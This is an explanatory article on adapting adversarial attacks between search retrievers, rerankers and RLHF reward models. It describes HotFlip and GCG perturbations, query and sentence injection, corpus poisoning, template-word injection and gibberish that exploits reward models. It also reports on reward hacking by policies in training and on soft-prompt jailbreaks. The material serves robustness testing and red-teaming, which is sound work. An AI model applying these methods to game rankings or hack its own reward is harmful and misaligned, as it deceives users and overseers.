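# Adapting adversarial attacks between retrievers, rerankers and reward models

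## Three models that score text, and what it means to attack them

A text scoring model is a language model that takes in a text and returns a number instead of writing a reply. Search engines use these scores to rank passages, and AI developers use them to decide which of a chatbot's answers to reinforce during training. An adversarial attack on a scoring model is a deliberate change to a text that raises its score without making the text better. Researchers have mostly developed these attacks separately for search and for AI training, although the models are closely related. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) proposes studying them together across three roles that a scoring model can have: retriever, reranker and reward model.

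### The three roles

Suppose someone types "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge" into a search engine that covers several million passages. Running a large language model over every passage for every query would take far too much computation, so search engines usually work in two stages, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*. A retriever picks a small set of candidates from the whole corpus (the searchable collection), and a reranker then sorts them more carefully.

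The retriever turns the query $q$ into a vector $E(q)$, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and turns each passage $p$ into a vector $E(p)$. It computes the two separately. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(q,p)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(p)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(p)\rVert}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Because a passage's vector does not depend on the query, the search engine can compute millions of passage vectors in advance and look up the nearest ones when a query arrives. Some retrievers leave out the division and use the inner product, so the score depends on the length of a passage's vector as well as its direction. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used the inner product in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, an early study of attacks on retrievers.

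A reranker takes the query and the passage together and returns a single number $f(q,p)$. This score doesn't break down into simpler parts, because the words of the query can influence how the network processes the words of the passage. Scoring this way takes more computing time per passage, so the reranker only handles the shortlist, for instance the top 100. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a retriever and a reranker built from the same family of language models. The retriever runs the model once on the query and once on the document, and each time uses the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) as the vector. The reranker puts both texts into one prompt asking whether the document fits the query, then compares the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

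A reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Suppose the prompt is "write a short email asking my landlord to fix the heating", and a chatbot drafts two responses. One politely names the fault and proposes a date for the repair, while the other repeats the complaint for five paragraphs. The first should score higher. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a small linear layer that converts the model's final internal state into one number. This is the same structure as a reranker, with a prompt in place of the query and a response in place of the passage. However, a reranker learns from relevance judgments, while a reward model learns from comparisons in which a person or another AI chose one response and rejected the other.

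### A training loss that all three can share

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model scores badly and that the training procedure pushes down. Tamber and colleagues trained all three kinds of model with softmax cross-entropy. Write $s^+$ for the score of the good text, $s^-_1,\dots,s^-_n$ for the scores of the bad ones, and $\tau$ for a constant, the temperature:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s^-_i/\tau}}$$

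The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the good text being the best in its group. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one. For retrievers and rerankers, Tamber and colleagues group one relevant passage with seven irrelevant ones for the same query. For reward models, they pair one chosen response with one rejected response.

With only two texts and $\tau=1$, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s^+}$ turns the loss into

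$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the standard loss for reward models. Developers usually derive it from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. If the chosen email scores two points above the rejected one, the model gives it a 0.88 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69.

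The temperature matters most for the retriever, because cosines can only range from −1 to 1. At $\tau=1$, even a perfect retriever, which gives the relevant passage a cosine of 1 and the seven others −1, would assign the relevant passage a probability of only about 0.51. Tamber and colleagues used $\tau=0.01$ for their retriever, so a relevant passage whose cosine is 0.05 higher than each of the others gets a probability of about 0.95.

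Not every model is trained this way. Zhang and colleagues trained their retriever with a contrastive loss of this general kind, but trained their reranker to answer "yes" or "no" for each document separately. Someone testing a reranker should find out which loss it was trained with, because scores mean somewhat different things under the two losses.

The shared loss $L$ depends only on the differences between scores for the same query. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves $L$ unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing without another response to the same prompt to compare it with. The loss also covers only the texts in the training set, which are mostly ordinary passages and responses. It doesn't directly limit the score of a passage with scrambled words or a stray sentence in the middle, and attackers search for high scores among texts like these.

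### Who the adversary is

Anyone who can publish text that a search engine indexes can try to attack its retriever and reranker. The usual motive is commercial, because publishers gain from appearing near the top of the results. Some have long exploited loopholes to get there, a practice called black-hat search engine optimisation. Attackers may also plant misinformation or abuse. Zhong and colleagues named Wikipedia and Reddit as places where outsiders can insert text, and they called the insertion of adversarial passages corpus poisoning. The attacker changes only the collection, not the model or its training data.

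*Led to Mislead* (2026) distinguishes adversaries who try to degrade search results across many queries from those who try to promote a particular document for one query. Liu and colleagues organise their survey by which of the two pipeline stages an attack targets. A retrieval attack gets a document into the shortlist, and a ranking attack moves a document up once it is there.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a field test of how easily planted text reaches users. Researchers invented ten harmless topics, each built around something that does not exist, and published one post per topic on each of three public sites, Sohu, YouTube and CSDN. They then put three queries per topic to ten AI search services every day for a week, which produced 2,100 responses. A topic counted as a success if any response cited a post or repeated one of its marker phrases. Doubao, Perplexity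 and Yuanbao cited the most topics, and DeepSeek cited none. The test is good evidence that outsiders' text gets into these systems. But the posts faced little competition because the topics were fictitious, so the test is weak evidence about how well the systems' scoring models would resist manipulation on a contested query.

A reward model's most important adversary is a language model in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot under training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Over many rounds, this amounts to a search for whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not people would like it, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation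 that drives the policy towards responses with high predicted reward but not correspondingly high true utility. Typical results are repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated answers.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training an explicit attacker, a "Hacker" policy, to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model, while a second model learned to detect the exploits. An ordinary policy isn't trained specifically to find weaknesses, but it also receives a score for each response and adapts, an advantage that someone who plants a web page lacks. Editing finished responses and submitting them to a reward model is a fairly static substitute for testing against such a policy.

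### An attack as a ranking error

For all these adversaries, Tamber and colleagues use one definition of success. Let $c$ be the query or prompt, $t^+$ the relevant passage or chosen response, $t^-$ the irrelevant passage or rejected response, and $S$ the model's score. Before the attack, the model has the order right: $S(c,t^+)>S(c,t^-)$. The attacker replaces $t^-$ with an altered version $\tilde t^-$ and succeeds if

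$$S(c,\tilde t^-)>S(c,t^+)$$

In the rice example, an altered passage about car tyres outranks the food-storage advice. In the landlord example, the five-paragraph complaint outranks the polite email. The attack manipulates the score, and the visible result is a ranking error. Attackers have two main ways to produce the altered text.

A perturbation attack edits the characters, words or tokens already in the text, usually in many small steps, and keeps the edits that raise the score. The crudest edits are typing errors and duplicated, deleted or swapped words. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues devised in 2018 to attack text classifiers, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacement will raise the score most. It is a white-box method, which means the attacker needs the model's parameters. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known attack on chat models, uses the same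 idea. MLM swaps take their replacements from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the surrounding text. Like the crude edits, they work in a black-box setting, where the attacker sees only the scores. HotFlip tends to produce nonsense, while texts altered by MLM swaps are often still readable.

Content injection inserts new words into a text without changing the existing ones. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, studied three simple versions in search. Query injection adds the user's query to an unrelated passage, and keyword injection adds only the query's main terms. Both descend from keyword stuffing, a trick of early web spammers. Sentence injection adds an arbitrary sentence, such as an advertisement, to a relevant passage. Because this passage is already relevant, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin compare it with the altered copy and count an error when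 the copy scores higher. An unrelated sentence cannot make a passage more relevant, so that order is clearly wrong. They were the first to test sentence injection on reward models, and they kept query injection for retrievers and rerankers.

### The case for studying the roles together

Search researchers write about corpus poisoning, RLHF researchers write about reward hacking, and chatbot researchers write about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Tamber and colleagues object that this division hides weaknesses the models share and encourages defences that fit a single attack. Their other reason for objecting is that a ranking error can be checked without defining harm.

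Harm is harder to define than it may seem. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated evaluators that jailbreak studies use to decide whether an attack worked. The evaluators define success differently. For example, JailbreakRadar accepts indirect or incomplete help, whereas JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. Mu ran all six on the same human-labelled responses, with the same underlying judge model for the five that need one. In a set of 330 responses with no outright refusals, human labellers had marked as failures about 35% of the responses that the JailbreakBench evaluator counted as successful jailbreaks. The best evaluator, JADES, did much better. Two studies of the same attack could therefore report quite different strengths because they used different evaluators.

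With scoring models the tester compares two numbers, but the test still depends on someone's earlier judgment that one passage was irrelevant, or that one email was worse than the other. Such judgments are easy for a passage about tyres and harder for two competent responses that differ in tone. Edits can also make the labels less clear. Tamber and colleagues note that an MLM swap may be a valid rewording, in which case a small rise in score is no real fault. A ranking error also counts the same whatever its severity, whether the passage in first place is garbled or gives dangerous medical advice.

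These drawbacks are acceptable in a test for comparing models. The definition works on any topic, needs no collection of harmful texts, and applies in all three roles with the same inequality. It is harder to apply to chatbots that generate open-ended text. An attack such as GCG can be described as raising a score, the probability of a target reply, but Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that adapting their method to open-ended generation would take further design choices. An earlier training method for chatbots relied on paired safe and unsafe responses, which again requires defining harm.

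### Two things that can transfer

An attack can move from one role to another by text transfer or method transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) used "transfer" for the case where the same adversarial example fools more than one model. For scoring models this is text transfer, in which the tester takes a text made against one model and gives it unchanged to another. In method transfer, the tester reuses only the procedure, running it against the new model to produce a new text.

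Zhong and colleagues ran their HotFlip procedure separately on each dense retriever they tried, and it produced effective passages against all of them. But the finished passages almost never fooled a different retriever. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) therefore tests white-box attacks and the direct transfer of finished documents separately.

The distinction is less clear for content injection, because the recipe involves no search against a particular model. Tamber and Lin ran sentence injection in two ways. In one, they inserted sentences into the passage each model already scored highest, so the texts differed from model to model. In the other, they started from a relevant passage that GPT-4o wrote for each query, which did not depend on the model under attack.

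## What to carry over: the finished text or the search method

A tester who has an attack that works on a reranker and wants to try it on a reward model must first choose between text transfer, which reuses the finished text, and method transfer, which reruns the search against the reward model. Text transfer takes much less work, but method transfer gives the tester far more information when the attack fails.

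### Access and computing time

In text transfer, the tester submits each finished text to the new model once and reads one score. This works even if the model's interface returns only that score, because all the searching took place on another model.

Carrying over the search method means running a new search for every text. In the perturbation attacks that Tamber and colleagues ran, each step scores 256 candidate texts and a search can last 512 steps, so attacking one passage can take about 131,000 scorings. HotFlip also requires access to the model's parameters.

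The time the search takes also depends on the model's role. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the attack of Zhong and colleagues and needed about four hours on one GPU to make a single 50-token passage. They cut this to 15 minutes by replacing each batch of queries with its average vector. This works because a retriever's inner product is linear, so averaging $E(q)\cdot E(p)$ over many queries gives the same result as taking the inner product of the average query vector and $E(p)$. A reranker has no separate query vector, so testers can't use this shortcut when they move the search to a reranker.

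Some procedures train a language model as the attacker. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this for reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, and each attacker took around 12 hours to train on 16 A100 GPUs. A developer can often do this for its own model, but an outside evaluator limited to submitting a few hundred texts probably has to rely on text transfer.

### Two networks that compute the same function

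*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument about which attacks should transfer. It aims to explain why text jailbreaks often carried over from one language model to another, while two earlier studies had failed to make image jailbreaks carry over between models that read both images and text. The argument separates attacks on a network's input from attacks on its representation, the numbers the network computes internally.

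Take a network that outputs one score:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the representation, a list of $H$ numbers computed from the input $x$, and $w$ is a list of $H$ weights that turns it into a score. A reward model with a linear layer on top has this form. Now use an invertible matrix $Q$ to build a second network:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

Its representation is different, but the matrices cancel in the score:

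$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x))=w\cdot\phi(x)=f(x)$$

The two networks therefore give every input the same score, so an adversarial input built for one works equally well on the other.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The second network's score changes by

$$\tilde w\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

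which is usually a different number. For example, let $H=2$ and $w=\delta=(1,0)$, so that the first score rises by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, then $Q\delta=(0,1)$ and the second score doesn't change at all.

To see how much of the effect survives on average, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. If $\delta$ may have at most length $\varepsilon$, the strongest attack on the first network points along $w$, so $\delta=\varepsilon w/\lVert w\rVert$. The transfer ratio is the change in the second score divided by the change in the first:

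$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}=\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A ratio of 1 means full transfer, 0 means none, and a negative ratio means the attack backfires. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so $R$ is usually near zero. Its mean is exactly zero, and its average size is

$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

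With $H=768$, the width of BERT-base, a small language model behind many retrievers, this comes to about 0.029. An attack that raised the first score by 10 points would change the second by about 0.3 points on average, lowering it half the time. By the paper's bound, $\Pr(|R|\ge t)\le 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$, the chance that at least a fifth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below one in two million.

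Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. For language models they used soft prompts, which are series of vectors that enter the model where word vectors would normally go and need not match any actual words. They tuned 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then fed the same vectors to other models of the same width. They attacked each of eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families five times. The soft prompts overwhelmingly failed on the other models. However, the attack was unstable even on the model it was tuned for, which Gupta and colleagues say limits what they can conclude.

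Soft prompts tuned on one model often worked just as well on closely related models. Gupta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saving versions along the way, 13 models in all. The representations of any two of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models that different developers had trained independently.

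A finished adversarial text counts as an attack on the input, even if HotFlip used gradients to find it, because the next model receives ordinary words. Soft prompts and other changes to a model's internal vectors are attacks on the representation, as are the continuous attacks that researchers run on process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Unless two models are closely related, a tester should expect to rerun representation attacks on each one. Rerunning is often the only option, since a vector of 768 numbers doesn't fit into a model that takes 4,096.

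### From the same function to different roles

Perfect transfer requires the two networks to agree on every input, including garbled ones. Real scoring models don't, even when they do the same job. Two retrievers may agree on ordinary passages because they trained on similar ones, but that training does little to make them agree on garbled text. An attack text can therefore fool one retriever and fail on another without contradicting the theorem.

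The condition is even weaker across roles, although this is an inference from the theorem that Gupta and colleagues did not test. A retriever and a reranker both approximate relevance to a query, which gives some reason to expect similar mistakes from them. A reward model instead approximates people's preferences between responses. A passage about car tyres with the rice question pasted into it might gain relevance points from the shared words, but the theorem doesn't imply that it would gain preference points too.

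The theorem doesn't rule out text transfer either, because two different functions can share a fault. Bukharin and colleagues found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, which looks a lot like query injection in search. The attacker model found this weakness without using any text from search, so it isn't a case of text transfer, but it suggests a text worth trying.

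Attacks may also transfer because developers often build rerankers and reward models from the same families of language models, which may give them the same weaknesses. The soft prompt results make this more plausible for two models fine-tuned from the same base. But Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama versions for at most 800 steps and kept them as text generators, and training a model to output scores may change it more. Tamber and colleagues built their retriever from BERT, their reranker from Qwen3 and their reward models from Llama, so comparing the three types wouldn't show whether a shared base helps.

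### Finished texts within one role

For rerankers, *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison of text transfer and method transfer. It presents an attack called RAF, which adds a short text to a product description to move the product up a list. RAF writes the text one token at a time. At each position, it uses gradients to shortlist tokens that should help the product and also read naturally, then computes the exact effect of each shortlisted token and samples one, favouring those that do best. The rerankers are chat models that read the whole list of products and write out a ranking, rather than scoring each product separately.

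Xing and colleagues made 30-token texts to promote cameras on Llama-3.1-8B and gave them unchanged to four other models. They also ran the full search on three of those models. The table shows the average rank of the promoted camera, where a lower number is better for the attacker.

| Reranker | Text carried over from Llama-3.1-8B | Search run on this model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | (source model) | 3.37 |
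| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 2.54 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 3.82 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 4.03 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | not run |

A new search did clearly better than the transferred text on Mistral, while the two differed little on DeepSeek. On Vicuna the transferred text did better, so the search on Vicuna itself must have missed better texts. A tester who only reruns the search can miss weaknesses that a transferred text would reveal.

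GPT-5.1 is a closed OpenAI model, so a search that needs gradients can't run on it. The RAF texts reached an average rank of 5.76 on GPT-5.1, compared with 5.95 for a rival attack. Xing and colleagues describe the texts as partly effective there, but don't claim that RAF reliably fools closed models. They put the average rank without any attack at 5.5, which is slightly better than 5.76. That baseline is an estimate rather than a measured result for GPT-5.1, so the figures don't show that the texts helped.

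For retrievers, the results depend heavily on the kind of attack. Li and colleagues confirmed Zhong and colleagues' finding that HotFlip passages transfer poorly. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) describes 50 HotFlip passages made against the retriever GTR-base for a medical collection. Their success rate in the top 20 results was 71.2% on GTR-base but zero on two other retrievers, ANCE and DPR, and on BM25, an older method that matches keywords.

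The failed transfer to ANCE mostly shows that the passages were specific to GTR-base, not that ANCE is robust to HotFlip. When Li and colleagues ran their faster version of the search on ANCE itself, with 50 passages and a different collection, at least one passage reached the top 20 for 43% of queries.

Passages that read more naturally seem to transfer better between retrievers. *RefineRAG* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) attacked chatbots that answer questions from retrieved passages. A language model first wrote passages supporting a chosen wrong answer, and MLM swaps then moved them closer to the question in the vector space of a retriever called Contriever. With Contriever as the retriever and Llama 2 as the chatbot, the attack produced the wrong answer for 90% of the questions from one dataset. *RefineRAG* reports success rates of up to 70% on the same dataset after transfer to other retrievers.

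But this number measures the whole system's success, much of which may have little to do with the retriever attack. Without the word swaps, the passages still succeeded about 86% of the time on Contriever. They were fluent, on-topic texts, which any decent retriever should rank fairly high. One of the new retrievers was also a fine-tuned version of Contriever. Comparing each passage's score on the new retriever before and after the swaps would test whether the swaps transfer.

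Text transfer looks weak among reward models. Bukharin and colleagues trained attackers against three leading reward models and tried the resulting responses on the others. Attacks on the Skywork model showed some weak transfer, but there was none between Nvidia's two Nemotron models. Each attacker had found a different fault: the Skywork model rewarded repeated prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron rewarded long responses with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron rewarded responses without punctuation.

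Method transfer worked much better. Human judges agreed that the attacker's response was the worse one in all the sampled pairs for Skywork and in about 80% for each Nemotron model. Zhang, Huo and colleagues had similar success in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), where they reran one procedure on reward models built from Llama and Qwen. Their attacker is a language model that learns only from the reward model's scores. Its output tokens are scrambled in a fixed way before the reward model scores them. When the scrambling was a random shuffle of the vocabulary, the gibberish outscored a GPT-5 answer to the same prompt 100% of the time on the Llama model and 93% of the time on the Qwen model. The successful gibberish looked different on each model. Random tokens scored far below the GPT-5 answers, so the reward models did not reward gibberish in general.

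Chat models that act as judges offer an apparent counterexample. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to write preambles, instructions that a chatbot reads before it answers a question. The training reward came from one judge, Command R+, yet three different judges all gave their highest scores to the answers written with these preambles. People rarely noticed anything odd about the answers. However, the judges may have agreed because they share a weakness or because some of the answers really were better. A reliable test requires independent evidence that the altered text is no better than the original.

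To find out what makes attacks transfer, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, attacked 63 text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. They varied one feature of the models at a time. Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into units, mattered most, followed by network architecture, then the type of word vectors and the depth of the network. Transfer also depended on direction. On news articles, examples made against BERT models fooled the older LSTM networks 36% of the time, while those made against LSTMs fooled BERT models only 19% of the time.

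Yuan and colleagues compared models that read characters, whole words or pieces of words. Nearly all current scoring models read pieces of words, so differences in tokenisation are now smaller. They may still matter for HotFlip, which picks tokens from one model's vocabulary. Another model may split the same text in different places and never receive the tokens that the search chose. A tester can at least record each model's tokeniser and test transfer in both directions.

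### Between search models and reward models

No published study appears to have made adversarial texts against a retriever or reranker and tested them unchanged on a reward model, or the reverse. Tamber and colleagues cover all three roles but rerun the search on each model. Their results show that the same procedures can find weaknesses in every role, but not that the weaknesses are the same.

The closest evidence comes from Tamber and Lin, who compared retrievers and rerankers with LLM relevance judges, which are chat models that rate a passage's relevance from 0 to 3. In an appendix, they gave the same passages to one model of each kind and found that some passages fooled more than one model, while others fooled only one. In their main experiments, they put the query three times at the start of a randomly chosen passage. The retriever BGE-base ranked the passage first in 17.5% of cases,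 and the reranker MiniLM did so in 24.7%, though these figures aren't directly comparable because the retriever searched a full collection while the reranker sorted 100 passages. The judge, GPT-4o, never scored such a passage 2 or higher. However, it was easily fooled by relevant passages that contained unrelated sentences, and gave about half of those passages a perfect score.

These results are for a relevance judge, so they provide little evidence about judgments of preference. They do suggest that text transfer between roles will vary by attack, and that one overall transfer rate would leave out most of what a tester needs to know.

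For a developer with full access to a model, rerunning the search is the better default. Trying borrowed texts as well takes little extra effort, and the Vicuna result shows that this can reveal faults a new search misses. A borrowed text that succeeds shows the tester a specific fault that both models share, but a failure reveals very little about the new model's robustness.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. A tester could start with questions for which a reranker and a reward model both prefer the same good answer to the same bad one, alter the bad answer until the reranker prefers it, and then score the altered answer with the reward model. The tester should also score copies of the bad answer with the same number of random edits, since any editing can shift a score, and then run the search on the reward model itself. If that search succeeds where the answers altered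 for the reranker failed, the reward model is vulnerable to the method but not to those texts. If both fail, the reward model may be robust, or the search may have been too small.

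## Fitting the attack to what each model reads

Before rerunning a search-engine attack on a reward model, a tester has to decide what will replace the query, the passages and the corpus. The first two columns of this table follow Tamber and colleagues' experiments, and the third lists where the match is inexact.

| In search | For a reward model | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | Prompt | A prompt can be a long instruction or a conversation with several turns |
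| Irrelevant passage | Rejected response | A rejected response usually addresses the prompt, only less well |
| Relevant passage | Chosen response | Many passages can be relevant to a query, but the test has one chosen response per prompt |
| Corpus or shortlist | Rival responses to the same prompt | The retriever searched 8.8 million passages and the reranker sorted 100, while each prompt had four responses |

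Treating rejected responses as the equivalent of irrelevant passages causes the most trouble. In search, Tamber and colleagues edited passages that human assessors had given the lowest relevance grade, comparable to the passage about car tyres in the rice example. A rejected response is usually a real attempt at the task. The five-paragraph complaint, for example, is a bad email, but it is still written to the landlord about the heating. An attack on a reranker therefore has to make an unrelated text look relevant, while an attack on a reward model has to make a relevant text look better than it is. A tester who wants a closer match to the search attack can start from a response to a different prompt.

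To succeed, an edited passage had to rank first among all the candidates, whereas an edited response only had to outscore the chosen response.

### What the model receives and what the attacker may edit

The retriever that Tamber and colleagues trained expects the prefix "passage: " before every passage and "query: " before every query. It averages the network's final outputs over all the tokens to get the vector, so every word in the passage affects the vector. Because the retriever processes the passage without the query, the attacker's only option is to move the passage's vector closer to the query's.

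Their reranker receives both texts in a fixed template, which starts with a question about how relevant the document is to the query, followed by the query and then the document. The reward model receives the whole conversation in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In both cases the text under attack comes after the query or prompt. The underlying Qwen and Llama models process text from left to right, so the query or prompt affects how they process the attacker's words, but not the reverse.

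The attacker may edit the passage, the document slot or the final response. Everything else should stay fixed, including the query, the prefixes, the template's instructions, earlier turns and the turn markers. Someone who publishes a web page doesn't write other people's queries, and a chatbot in training doesn't write the user's prompt. This rule is easy to break by accident because the search code often handles the whole input as one list of tokens. Code borrowed from adversarial training needs particular care because one of the training methods that Tamber and colleagues used alters every token, including those in queries and prompts. Used as an attack, it would change text that a real attacker couldn't edit.

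A tester can also limit which part of a passage the attack can edit. In their printed examples, Tamber and colleagues changed only the second half of the passage in several attacks. This makes the edits less likely to turn an irrelevant passage into a relevant one, because the first half is still about something else.

Some of the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found against a Llama reward model contained the written names of reserved special tokens, which developers set aside for formatting. If the tokeniser converts such a name back into the real token, the response can contain formatting that ordinary text cannot. Some systems remove these names from users' text and others may not, so a tester should find out what the real system does and do the same in the test.

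### Where to put added text

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) attacked two families of process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They searched for short token sequences that would raise the rewards of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems, and had to put the tokens in different places for the two families.

The attack on the Skywork models added the tokens after the solution. The reward is the score at the last step, which depends on everything before it, so tokens at the end can still raise the reward.

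The Qwen model was trained to find the first wrong step, and its reward is the lowest step score. Each step's score depends only on the question and the solution up to that point, so if a wrong third step scores 0.1, nothing added later can raise the reward above 0.1. Tiwari and colleagues therefore put the tokens between the question and the solution, where they could affect every step's score.

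With 100 added tokens, the average reward on eight new problems rose from 0.305 to 0.924 on the smallest Skywork model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the attack failed on Qwen because its reward is the lowest score. But Qwen also differed from the smallest Skywork model in size and in where the tokens were placed, and the reward barely changed on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model either, rising from 0.320 to 0.377. Testing the Skywork models with the tokens before the solution, as on Qwen, would show how much the position contributed.

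A tester should also check whether the model treats the added text as a separate step. If it does, the text gets its own score, and if the reward is the lowest step score, a low score for the added text would lower the whole reward.

Position matters for rerankers too. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) inserted words into passages at the start, at the end or at random. The older reranker monoT5 mostly scored passages higher when the words were at the start, while models based on BERT generally did so when they were at the end. A tester who reuses only the position that worked on the first model could miss a weakness in the second. Tamber and colleagues avoided this by dividing their simple injections evenly between the start, middle and end of the text.

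### Attacks that depend on a template

Parry and colleagues inserted words from monoT5's template into passages. The template labels the query and the document and ends with a label for relevance, and monoT5's score is the probability that the next word is "true". They guessed that a passage containing these template words would score higher, whatever the query.

This often worked. On the base-size version of monoT5, repeating the relevance label five times at the start of a passage moved it up by about 64 places on average, in lists of 1,000 results for one set of test queries. On the largest version, the same change gave no average gain on those queries. The explanation isn't simple, because on the smallest version an unrelated control word in the same format moved passages up by about 112 places, compared with 13 for the relevance label. The control words did not work beyond the T5 family,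 which Parry and colleagues take as a sign that the structure of the template matters. Some template words also moved passages up on models without such a template, but by less.

A tester can therefore still borrow words from the template, but has to take them from the new model's template. The reranker of Tamber and colleagues has no relevance label at the end and gets its score from a linear layer, so there is no answer word to plant. A reranker that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" does have answer words. For a retriever, the nearest equivalents are the prefixes. A chat template mostly offers role names and turn markers, which a well-built system should prevent an attacker from using.

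### Query injection and repeated prompts

Sentence injection carries over to reward models fairly easily. Query injection, which Tamber and colleagues used only on retrievers and rerankers, is harder to adapt. If inserting the rice question into a passage about tyres moves that passage to first place, the retriever or reranker has clearly made a mistake. But a helpful answer may well begin by restating the question, so a small rise in reward after adding the prompt isn't necessarily a fault.

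Repeating the prompt can still be a useful test if the tester is clear about what it measures. There are at least three versions:

- The response consists only of the prompt. This tests whether the model accepts repetition in place of an answer, as one reward model did in the experiments of Bukharin and colleagues.
- The tester adds the prompt to a rejected response. This tests whether restating the task can make up for a worse answer. The landlord email is no better for having the user's request pasted above it, so it should still lose to the chosen one.
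- The tester adds the prompt to a response written for a different prompt. This comes closest to query injection in search, because the starting text really is irrelevant.

The second version adds the prompt to a rejected response. That response was already on topic, so this version doesn't test whether the model can mistake an unrelated text for a relevant one. In all three versions, the tester should also try adding a different prompt of similar length. If it raises the score as much as the user's actual prompt does, the model is probably rewarding extra length or a familiar format rather than a match with the user's request.

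Some reward models' scores may depend little on the prompt. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question from the input, the average reward fell by only 0.07 on the Qwen model and 0.20 on Skywork. They also swapped in unrelated questions, but those results are hard to interpret because they describe Skywork as reliably penalising the mismatch and Qwen as largely missing it, while the average drop in their summary statistics is larger for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Both models score steps in mathematics, where a solution often repeats the important numbers from the question, so general reward models may behave differently. But if removing the prompt hardly changes a model's score, any gain from repeating the prompt probably has little to do with relevance.

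### Faults that can pass for results

Technical faults can make a model look more or less robust than it is. Many of them occur when converting text to tokens or tokens back to text.

Each model family has its own vocabulary, a numbered list of tokens, and the same number usually stands for different tokens in different lists. If a tester saves an attack as token numbers and loads it into a model from another family, the text changes completely. Zhang and colleagues did this on purpose in one version of their gibberish attack. They decoded a Qwen model's token numbers with a Llama vocabulary and replaced any number beyond the end of the Llama list with the last valid one. A tester who makes this switch by accident will get nonsense, perhaps with one odd token repeated many times. Saving attacks as plain text prevents this mistake.

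Plain text can still carry changes made by the first model. In Tamber and colleagues' printed examples, the retriever's HotFlip text is entirely in lower case, even in sentences the search left alone, probably because the retriever's tokeniser discards capitals. The reranker's HotFlip text keeps its capitals. If a tester gives the lower-case text to a reward model, both the attack and the missing capitals may affect the score. Scoring a lower-case copy of the original text, without the attack, would separate the two effects.

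HotFlip and GCG can also produce token sequences that the tokeniser would never produce from text. For example, the search may place the token "un" before the token "able". When saved as text, they become "unable", which the tokeniser may turn into a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one that scored highly in the search.

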